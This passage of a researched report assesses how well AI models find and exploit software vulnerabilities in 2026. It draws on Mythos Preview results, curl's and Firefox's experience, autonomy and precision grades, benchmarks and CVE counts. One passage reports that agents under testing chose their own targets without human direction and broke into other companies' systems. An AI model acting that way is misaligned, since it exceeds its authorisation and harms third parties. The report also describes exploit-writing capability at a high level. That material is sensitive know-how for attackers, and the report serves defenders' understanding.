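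Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, also considers the system around the model more important than the model itself. AISLE sells such a system, which Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits with finding six of 18 recent flaws in curl, a program that transfers data. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the code in which Mythos Preview had made some of its best-known discoveries. All eight recognised a buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another declared the OpenBSD code robust.

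*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort had told the models where to look, which is a large part of finding a vulnerability. Fort acknowledged that the test didn't cover the whole search. He also gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code three times each, and only one model correctly called it safe every time.

Fort answered the objection with an experiment on whole operating systems, described in *System Over Model*. His scanner gave about 35,000 FreeBSD source files to one of OpenAI's cheapest models. For each file, the model wrote a briefing, looked for flaws and then reviewed its own findings sceptically, without running the program. Hundreds of candidates remained. Fort examined the best 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old, though FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious it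 was. The model fees for this and a similar scan of OpenBSD came to under $100. Cheap models can therefore find real flaws without a hint, if someone is willing to sort through the results.

A better model improves results even when the scaffold stays the same, especially when writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview gained full control of a program ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. The internet company Cloudflare found that other leading models caught many of the same flaws in its code as Mythos Preview did, but failed to link them into a working exploit. Cloudflare still used an elaborate scaffold, running up to 50 agents in parallel because a single agent wasn't enough, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*.

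Galea Curmi and Wilde made the most direct comparison in October 2026. They ran four models on about 150 files of a real program whose flaws were not yet public. The models received brief instructions, detailed instructions, or detailed instructions with a map of how the program's functions connect. The table shows the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run.

| Model | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and map |
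|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

They emphasise the difference between the first and last columns. Weighted by severity, the gain was 86% for Gemma, the smallest model, and only 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four. But the middle column suggests that most of the benefit came from better instructions, since adding the map helped only Gemma. Even that is uncertain, because each figure averages just two runs and a model's total could change by a third from one run to the next. GLM-5.1's runs with detailed instructions also cost three times as much as those with the map, so it may simply have searched for longer in those runs.

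A wider test tried 24 combinations of model and agent software, which together found 265 vulnerabilities. The best combination used GLM-5.3 and found 160 of them. GLM-5.3 found more per run than GPT-5.5 and cost less per vulnerability. Of the 265 vulnerabilities, 38 were each found by only one model, so a team that can afford it does better with several models. The test didn't include Mythos Preview.

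Strong models may gain more from a good scaffold than these results imply. *MetaVul* (October 2026) describes a program that repeatedly revises a scaffold to make a model better at telling a vulnerable function from its corrected version. The best revisions raised Opus 4.6's score by as much as 23.3 percentage points, and a cheaper model's by as much as 25.8 on a separate set of functions.

Bajaj and colleagues favor a structured process after using agents to search kernels, drivers, web applications and firmware, the software built into devices. They got the best results by having agents study the target, choose which kinds of flaw to look for, form hypotheses and test each one. When they simply asked for vulnerabilities in a piece of firmware, the agent mostly guessed. They were reporting their experience and did not run a controlled comparison, and they used publicly available models weaker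 than Mythos Preview.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Carlini's agents had help. They could run the program and use a debugger and a memory checker, and another agent reviewed their reports. Stronger models seem to need less guidance about where to look, but nobody has shown that they can do without a way to test what they find.

### Where agents struggle

False reports were the main complaint about AI until early 2026. Mozilla recalls that open-source developers mostly knew AI-written reports as "unwanted slop" that took seconds to produce but a long time to disprove. The rate of false reports still varies widely. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's wider test, 5.5% to 34.5% of the security findings that models kept after rechecking were false or could not be confirmed.

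Running the program doesn't always show whether a vulnerability is real. Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications and tried out a demonstration of each, but many were still false. One reported flaw would have revealed cloud login details for several important applications, but only a developer who already had the organisation's login for GitHub, a site that stores code, could trigger it. In another case, an agent reported that one user could see another's data, but the application was designed to let them share it. Memory checkers can't determine whether such behaviour is a vulnerability, so agents are least reliable on the logic errors that fuzzers can't find at all.

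Flaws that depend on timing are difficult to find for a different reason, because the same input may trigger the flaw once and then fail a thousand times. Bajaj and colleagues found the four-year-old Linux flaw by having an agent pick out related functions and point a fuzzer at them. The agent then needed several hours and many failed attempts to work out what caused the crash. Writing an exploit was harder, and the agent was stuck for two days until a human expert thought of a way to slow down one of the two operations whose timing triggers the flaw.

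There is less evidence about cryptographic protocols. AISLE's full system found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, so AI can find mistakes in encryption software, although Fort's cheap scanner reliably caught only a handful of them. That doesn't show AI can find weaknesses in a protocol's design, since a program can follow a bad design perfectly. Context can mislead an agent here too. One of Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported blank encryption keys in a Bluetooth device as a vulnerability, but recorded radio traffic later showed that the device didn't use encryption and the code with the blank keys never ran.

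Much commercial software comes without source code, only as instructions for the processor. The Ptaceks think this offers little protection because agents can read those instructions directly. Bajaj and colleagues found that agents did poorly with Windows drivers until the drivers had been run through a decompiler, which reconstructs something like the original code. Agents did clearly better when functions and data had good names, but even then most of their hypotheses were wrong. The Ptaceks may still turn out to be right, because in one session on an Apple driver, the researchers forgot to start the decompiler and the agent found problems anyway by reading the raw instructions with a basic tool.

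Testing a hypothesis about firmware may require the device itself. An agent investigating a Bluetooth product asked the researchers to buy a radio sniffer and recommended particular models. It also needed someone to handle the hardware.

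## Have AI systems overtaken human researchers?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The claim is well supported for the number of flaws AI finds and the speed at which it writes exploits. It is less well supported for precision, and nobody has shown that AI finds flaws that the best people could not.

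### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined Anthropic at the launch, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would use them for attacks, and it wanted the most important software fixed by then. In October 2026 it merged the project into a wider programme with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

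Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues think the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Their main examples were old flaws in well-tested software, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

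A third, more serious flaw was in FreeBSD. It was 17 years old and let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that used FreeBSD to share files. The code copied part of each message into a space with 96 bytes free, but checked its length against a limit of 400 bytes. Within several hours, Mythos Preview had scanned hundreds of files, found this mistake and written a working exploit, with no human help after the first request. Another company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

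Outsiders could check little else at first. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, it published a digital fingerprint of its report so that it could later prove the report had existed in April.

### Does AI find more flaws?

The clearest count of bugs found with AI comes from Firefox. Mozilla's developers first searched the browser with Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. They then searched it with an early version of Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that this led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150. By comparison, Mozilla was fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025.

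Other organisations had similar results. Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that several of them were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had found 23,019 suspected flaws of all severities. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that in under three weeks the new models had done a year's worth of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

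AI finds far more flaws than people did without it, but it is harder to say how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview itself. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that spending on the search rose at the same time. A company that raises its spending from $10,000 to $1 million will find more flaws with any decent model. Epoch AI calls the practical gain in discovery unclear. The Firefox comparison has the same weakness, since Mozilla was also improving the system around the model.

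A scan of curl, the data-transfer program, comes closer to isolating the model's contribution, because other AI tools had already searched the code and led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) writes that somebody ran Mythos Preview on the program's 178,000 lines. Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, expected a long list. The resulting report contained five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

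Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools, though he acknowledged that it might do better on other software. The earlier tools' higher totals don't show that they were better, because they had searched first and removed the easy flaws. The scan suggests that they had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl.

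Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), calling it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. In his May newsletter, he had cited two findings as evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller models, though only after showing them which code to look at.

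Schneier disputes Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Even if he is right, his objection doesn't support the case that human researchers are still ahead. If models that anyone can buy find flaws as well as Mythos Preview does, then Mythos Preview is not the only system that has overtaken most people. Stenberg similarly thinks all the modern models are good at finding flaws, and far better than earlier code analysers.

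By the autumn of 2026, hardly anyone was looking for vulnerabilities without AI, which made it difficult to compare AI with human researchers. Stenberg wrote in October that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months, and that AI had played some part in every one. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May, a period of almost thirty years.

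### Does AI find them more cheaply?

The computing is cheap. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg and found several important vulnerabilities. They also asked Mythos Preview to write exploits for Linux flaws that were already public. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They estimate that a skilled researcher would have needed days to weeks for each flaw, and a few weeks of a specialist's time costs more than $2,000.

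People still have to check the results, and that can cost more than the search. Suppose a $10,000 search produces 50 reports, and an expert paid $150 an hour spends four hours on each. Checking then costs $30,000, for a total of $40,000. That works out to about $890 per real vulnerability if 45 of the reports are real, but $8,000 if only five are.

Whether AI is cheaper overall therefore depends heavily on precision. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's biggest improvement at finding flaws was in its precision. Because the model is good at writing exploits, it can test whether a suspected flaw is real before a person has to look at it.

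### Is AI more precise?

When Anthropic announced the model, it reported that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports. Schneier (2026), writing with the computer scientist David Lie, objected that this figure left out false alarms. They noted that other models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible-sounding flaws in code that has already been fixed. They argued that nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were typical without knowing the false-alarm rate.

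In May Anthropic partly answered this objection. Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real. The answer is only partial because Schneier and Lie had asked about unfiltered output, whereas in the method that Carlini and colleagues describe, another run of the model discards weak reports before any person sees them. For a maintainer who has to read the reports, though, the rate after filtering matters more.

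The model's severity ratings also looked less accurate in the same check than they had in April. The reviewers lowered the ratings of almost a third of the real flaws, whereas the contractors in the earlier sample had judged only 11% of the ratings too high or too low.

Few organisations have compared Mythos Preview's precision with that of human testers. Cloudflare used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considers the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic reported this judgement without giving either rate.

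curl's experience in November was much less flattering. The project had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source software for vulnerabilities, and it received 45 reports at once. Stenberg describes what the maintainers made of them:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
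| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended replacing safe code with a version that would have created the flaw it warned about.

By the strict definition, precision was 11%. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real mistake in the code, almost the same rate the outside firms found. Most reports therefore described real bugs that didn't matter for security. Mythos Preview's scan in May had shown the same pattern. It described about twenty bugs with hardly any false positives, but only one of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities turned out to be a vulnerability.

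The two rates aren't strictly comparable. The outside firms checked flaws that the model had rated as serious, while the scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings in curl as low severity. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Still, ordinary bugs made up about 43% of the vulnerability reports it had received earlier in the year, compared with 80% of the scanner's.

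VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's public list of findings, thinks the findings fit curl's experience. The company lists questions that a program's maintainers can best answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty component, whether someone has already reported the flaw, and whether the project ever promised to protect against it. An outside reviewer who confirms that a bug is real may not know the answers.

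### Grading autonomy and precision

The broadest attempt to answer this question is the November 2026 survey by Lbath and colleagues, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and at universities in France and the United States. They graded each AI system separately on how much of the work it does by itself and how often its results are correct.

The autonomy scale copies the one for self-driving cars and runs from A0 to A5. At A0 the system contributes nothing. At A1 it advises a person who does all the work, and at A2 it carries out steps that a person specifies, such as writing a fuzzing harness. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but someone has to prepare each target or step in when it gets stuck. At A4 it finishes the task alone on a target that a person chose. At A5 it also picks its own targets and works through many of them over long periods. Having a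 person check the results afterwards doesn't lower the grade.

The precision scale runs from C0 to C3. At C0, most results are wrong, and Lbath and colleagues don't count an autonomy level reached at C0. At C1, most results are right. At C2, they are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 means C2 precision in code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

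AI agents did much of the grading. They searched a collection of 53,057 sources and had to support each grade with a quotation, which a program compared with the original text. Two authors then reviewed every grade. In a first test on 16 recent cases, the authors' and agents' grades for autonomy matched in only ten. The authors clarified the rules and had the agents grade everything again, after which 15 of 16 matched. All the grading agents were Claude models, and some of the evidence concerned other Claude models, so the reliability of the grades depends heavily on the human review.

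The table gives the precision that systems had reached by November 2026 while working without human intervention (A4).

| Task | Restricted to partners | Open to the public | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerability | Expert, even in long-audited code | Expert | Expert |
| Confirming it | Expert, even in long-audited code | Expert | Expert |
| Writing a patch | Expert | Mostly right | Mostly right (inferred) |
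| Checking a patch | Expert | Mostly right | Mostly right (benchmark only) |

AI systems had reached expert precision before Mythos Preview. In May 2025 software maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, an agent that needed some human help. In June an agent from the company XBOW worked unaided, and 72% of its 886 closed bug bounty reports proved genuine. In August a system for Android apps reached 97%. By these grades, Mythos Preview added expert precision in code that specialists had already searched thoroughly.

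There is less evidence about patches. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. The expert grade for patching is based on OpenAI's Defense Factory service, whose partners later withdrew only 0.53% of its fixes. The withdrawal rate is an indirect measure, since an incomplete fix may stay in place because nobody notices the problem. Lbath and colleagues call patching and checking patches the least measured part of their survey.

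The grades can't show that AI has surpassed people, because the highest grade means equal to experts. They also measure only precision, so an overly cautious agent could earn an expert grade while missing most of the flaws. The top grade for long-audited code relies heavily on Anthropic's published 90.6% figure, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure.

### Does AI write exploits faster?

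The case for AI is strongest in turning flaws into working exploits. Anthropic's staff asked Opus 4.6 to do this with a set of Firefox flaws, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and came close another 29 times. Some of the successful attempts exploited the same vulnerabilities. The target was also a test version of one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that normally stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

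In a harder test on Linux, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws and asked which ones looked exploitable. It chose 40 and wrote a working exploit for more than half of them. It also took full control of a Linux machine nearly a dozen times, starting from an ordinary account and linking two to four vulnerabilities each time.

Equally skilled people take much longer to write exploits. Professional testers told Anthropic that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. RAND similarly found that BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days per exploit.

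Outside tests support the claim of a large improvement. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the government's AI Security Institute, also describes a step up, with the largest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* draws the same conclusion from the independent tests, but adds that Opus 4.6 had already been a notable jump two months earlier.

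Epoch AI also explains why Schneier and others thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Several tests were also so easy for both models that they couldn't reveal a difference.

Mythos Preview couldn't exploit some of the flaws it found. It found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. It also found a way for a customer's program to corrupt the memory of the cloud machine hosting it, but couldn't exploit that either. Carlini and colleagues don't report how human specialists would have done on the same flaws, so the best specialists may still be ahead on the most heavily defended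 targets.

The best models have improved only a little since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, completed 36.7% of the simulated attacks in a test called CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Other developers caught up quickly. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, on flaws in browser engines, the parts of a browser that run a website's code. GLM-5.3 wrote a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%.

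### What benchmarks add

Benchmarks let researchers compare models on the same tasks, which results on real software rarely allow. One of the best known, CyberGym, contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities. The model receives a description of each one and must produce an input that crashes the program. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as its imperfect questions allow.

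*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that CyberGym does not closely resemble real vulnerability research. CyberGym's descriptions can name the faulty function, so the model skips much of the search. It also supplies a fuzzing harness, so the model can succeed by adjusting one input file without understanding the whole program. And it counts a crash only if the official patch prevents it, so a model gets no credit for reaching the same flaw by a route the patch does not block.

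One benchmark has 344 flaws from the Linux kernel and the browser engines of Chrome and Firefox. Models have to write a program or script that triggers each flaw, and another model judges whether it triggered the right one. GPT-5.5 solved 58%, the best result of the six models tested. GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved only 13, or about 4%. OpenAI has since adopted the benchmark to test newer models, including GPT-5.6.

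We can't tell much from a score of 58% about whether AI has overtaken people unless we know how human experts would do on the same 344 flaws. The models are also told that a flaw exists and what to trigger, whereas a researcher reading new code may be looking for something that isn't there. And because the flaws are public, a model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Carlini and colleagues found Mythos Preview citing published guides to a few of the Linux flaws they gave it.

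ZeroDayBench and several similar tests also use real vulnerabilities, but Lee and colleagues note that people have to build each task by hand. That makes it hard to add new flaws as fast as models improve. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code.

Zero-days are better evidence because the model could not have been taught the answer. Lee and colleagues came across three while building and running their tests. One was a way to escape the sandbox in Chrome's engine, and Google paid them $20,000 for it. In some ways that payment is stronger evidence than the 58%, since Google had good reason to reject a bad report.

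### Does AI find flaws that people could not?

AI systems don't seem to have overtaken human researchers so far. Mozilla wrote that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. But The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* adds that no human team could have found so many so quickly. Stenberg hasn't seen AI report a new kind of vulnerability in curl, only new examples of familiar mistakes.

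Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Mythos Preview's exploits used well-known techniques, though sometimes in new combinations. They argue that this offers little reassurance, because most human attackers don't invent techniques either.

The old flaws survived because people's attention is limited. The FreeBSD mistake is simple once somebody looks at the right line, but people missed it for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues think people skip such code because they assume someone has already checked it. A model can read every important file in a project without guessing which ones deserve the time, so it finds flaws that people could also have found.

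AI has some advantages besides patience. Stenberg notes that it can examine code for kinds of computer that curl's developers have no means of testing. It can also use details of internet protocols and other people's libraries to detect where curl breaks their rules. When curl's human reviewers can find nothing more wrong with a complicated change, an AI reviewer now commonly finds another problem or two. But Stenberg still considers the human reviews better overall, because they catch different things.

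### What may remain human

The Ptaceks' friend thought that unpublished techniques would keep the very best researchers ahead of AI. Similarly, Schneier and Lie expect models to do worst on programs unlike those in their training data, such as the software in industrial controls, medical devices and regional banks. An engineer who knows such a system well could supply knowledge the model lacks.

Nobody seems to have measured how large this gap is. Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence against it, having used Mythos Preview to find flaws in closed-source operating systems and phone firmware without the original source code. But phones and desktop computers are among the best-documented machines, so this is weak evidence about less well-documented devices, such as hospital infusion pumps.

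People also choose what to search. Anthropic's staff picked the projects, and the model only ranked the files inside them. However, Lbath and colleagues record that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing chose their own targets. Without human direction, they attacked other companies' systems and broke in through unknown vulnerabilities. Models can therefore select a target, but whether they choose well depends on what someone wants to protect or attack. A hospital, for example, cares most about the devices keeping its patients alive, even if the flaws in its website are easier to find.

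AI's clearest remaining weakness is judging the impact of a flaw. Stenberg wrote in October that AI was still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, and the scanner's 45 reports a few weeks later supported this. He also said that human reporters are bad at it. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview rates severity better than earlier models did, so AI may already match the average researcher at this. People who maintain the software and know how others use it still do better. Stenberg points out that the bugs AI finds tend to be ones that no user has run into.

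For now, the most capable researcher is probably an expert who uses AI. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) draws on the experience of early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It suggests that results may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct the models and check their findings. An expert can point a model to the code that matters and dismiss a trivial finding in minutes. A beginner can now produce a convincing report but may not know whether it describes a vulnerability.

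## Has AI discovery risen steadily or jumped?

By August 2025, an AI agent could find vulnerabilities on its own and be right as often as an expert, yet the number of newly published vulnerabilities stayed near its usual level for the rest of that year. Between January and October 2026, the monthly count of new CVE records almost quadrupled. Whether AI discovery rose steadily or jumped matters because defenders can adapt more easily to gradual progress.

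### What people predicted

Schneier wrote in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (November 2024) that AI systems weren't yet very good at finding flaws but were getting better. He had been writing about the possibility of AI finding them since at least 2018. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) described a possible gradual path. Working out how a program functions without its source code was slow manual work until tools such as IDA Pro made it possible for many more people. AI discovery might spread in the same way, starting with tools that researchers control by script and ending with automated research.

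The tone of commentary changed in February 2026, after Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 500 serious flaws. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, called the result amazing and quoted a passage stressing that the model had needed no special tools or prompts. *Vulnerability Finding*, a post on Adam Shostack's security blog, declared an inflection point but noted that the published flaws were in "semi-hard targets" such as Ghostscript, which interprets files for printing, and not in Chrome or the remote-login program OpenSSH.

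On 30 March, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* made the boldest forecast, that within a few months much of the important research, maybe even most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for zero-days. The Ptaceks estimated that researchers had been spending 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles, which models can now solve for anyone. They expected a jump because they thought a shortage of expert attention had protected most software. A well-built defence weakens gradually as attackers improve, but a router that was safe only because no expert had bothered with it loses that protection as soon as attention becomes plentiful.

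The Ptaceks put the idea to veteran researchers, and none disagreed with its direction. Some were already seeing sharp increases in confirmed reports. Others had run simple agent loops on software they had previously examined, and the agents found serious flaws that the researchers had missed. Their only doubts were about how far the change would go, since layered defences might keep exploits difficult and agents might lack techniques that nobody had written down. Neither doubt gives much reason to expect the discovery of ordinary flaws to rise slowly.

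In the Hacker News discussion of *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a self-described sceptic complained of speculation and extrapolation with "very little actual data", which was a fair criticism in March. Others brought up fuzzing, and one commenter agreed that fuzzers had caused a surge and then an equilibrium. But the commenter pointed out that fuzzers also leave behind large piles of unchecked crashes, most of them useless to an attacker, and argued that models would deliver working exploits.

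Users of the social network Mastodon had a similar argument the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The user tef (2026) wrote that a fuzzer will always find a bug given enough processor time, so impressive results usually demonstrate resources rather than clever algorithms. Someone replied that this was true but missed the point, because the resources needed to find flaws that had survived many earlier searches had apparently fallen dramatically. The reply is more relevant to security, because if a search that used to cost $1 million now costs $10,000, many more people can afford it, whether or not the method is clever.

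### Capability rose one level at a time

Readers can use Lbath and colleagues' autonomy scale to check whether the systems themselves improved suddenly. The table shows when a system first reached each level of discovery on real software.

| Date | What the system could do | How often its findings were right |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Carry out steps that a person specified (A2) | Mostly |
| October 2024 | Plan and run a search, with help when stuck (A3) | Mostly |
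| May 2025 | The same | As often as an expert's |
| June 2025 | Finish a search alone (A4) | Mostly |
| August 2025 | The same | As often as an expert's |
| May 2026 | The same | As often as an expert's, even in long-audited code |
| July 2026 | Choose its own targets (A5) | Mostly |

No system skipped a level, and the new levels arrived nine, eight and thirteen months apart. The June 2025 entry is the weakest, because staff at XBOW, which built the agent, reviewed its reports before sending them. Without that entry, A4 dates from August 2025 and the gaps are nine, ten and eleven months. By October 2025, at least six months before Mythos Preview, agents could also write and check patches alone.

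The six-level scale is coarse, though, and a model could become ten times cheaper, or far better at writing exploits, without moving up a level. Mythos Preview did improve abruptly at exploits, succeeding 181 times in the Firefox experiment, compared with twice for Opus 4.6. Eight days before Anthropic published that result, the Ptaceks had predicted that models would improve in a sudden jump rather than gradually. They were writing mainly about exploit development, and they were right about that, but the models' progress at finding flaws looks more gradual. Even on Epoch AI's index, which consists mostly of exploit tests, Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend.

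Most people also get access to a capability later than the first system reaches it. Lbath and colleagues found that systems anyone could sign up for reached unattended discovery at expert precision in May 2026, about nine months after the first system did. Open-weight models reached it in October 2026, about fourteen months after the first system. These delays are upper limits because they depend on when somebody documented a result. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months.

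### The public record jumped

CVE records show a much sharper change. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. January 2026 had 4,302 records, close to the monthly average of about 3,960 in the first ten months of 2025. By October the monthly count had reached 16,949, a rate of growth that doubles it every four and a half months.

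The list had been growing for years, but far more slowly. According to CISA figures cited by Greig (2026) in *Google*, submissions to the US national vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. In the first three months of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier, hardly faster than the old trend. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore came after March. In September, experts projected 96,000 new records for the whole year. At October's pace, the list would pass that total before the middle of November.

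These dates lag behind the discoveries. If a finder reports a flaw in April and the maker takes the usual 90 days to fix it, the record may not appear until July. A single burst of discovery in April could therefore look like a steady climb over several months. But most flaws from that burst should have reached the public list by August, unless many fixes were late, and the count kept rising into October. This suggests people kept finding more flaws throughout the summer.

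The flaws were also rated more severe. The share of scored records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A change in which organisations issued the records could explain the rise, so Lbath and colleagues recalculated the share using the 2025 mix of issuers throughout. The adjusted share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the latest months. It was therefore already rising by four points a year before the surge. At that rate it would have reached about 50% in 2026, which leaves only about seven points to explain.

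Reports of old flaws are better evidence that searching has improved. Among flaws whose age is known, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many severe ones at least ten years old per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. New code, including code that AI wrote, can't have caused those flaws. The multiple exaggerates the shift towards old flaws, though, because reports of newer ones rose too. Old flaws' share of the records with known ages rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but only 2 to 3% of those elsewhere.

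Some descriptions of the surge are more dramatic than the data, which show about a threefold rise in a single month's share of all published records. In November, Schneier (2026) quoted a comment in *AI Vulnerability Finding* that 3% of all critical flaws in recorded history had come to light in the past month, and he agreed that "It is a new world out there". But any recent month makes up a large share of a growing list. October's records of all severities made up 5.6% of everything published since 2018, while an average month in 2025 made up just under 2% of the total at the end of that year.

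### What kinds of flaws AI finds

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, compared flaws that AI had probably discovered with all the others. According to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), half of the AI-found flaws, but only 26% of the others, let an attacker run their own commands on someone else's machine (remote code execution).

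Google also gave each flaw a risk rating of its own, separate from the usual severity score. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the shares for January to August 2026:

| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws were much less likely to be trivial, but no more likely to fall in the top risk categories. Google gives its high rating only to flaws that an attacker can exploit reliably, usually on a wide scale, and without major obstacles. So Markovic's headline fits the remote code execution figures better than the risk ratings.

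Google's researchers think the pattern largely reflects where people point their agents. Research teams tend to aim them at important infrastructure and at the boundaries between ordinary users and administrators, where any flaw is likely to matter. In one of Google's examples, an agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw by itself in BeyondTrust software that companies use to give staff and technicians remote access to their machines.

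The survey's results support that explanation. Lbath and colleagues compared records that credit an AI system with other records from the same issuers, and found that about the same share were rated high or critical in both groups. If AI were especially good at finding severe flaws, its share should have been higher. The two analyses use different ratings, so this isn't a perfect test, but choice of target looks like the main reason AI's finds seem more serious.

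AI products are also a new source of flaws, but they add too few to explain the surge. Mascellino reports that Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, 782 of them in programs that coordinate agents. CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVE records by September, so AI software accounts for about 2% of them.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Very few vulnerability records name an AI system as the finder. Lbath and colleagues counted 268 such records for 2025 and 2,290 for January to October 2026. These made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026. This rise accounts for only about 4% of the total increase in records.

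This share is a minimum, and the true one could be far higher. Most CVE records don't mention any tool, and the format has no standard label for AI. Markovic adds that cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without asking for a CVE record. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before October.

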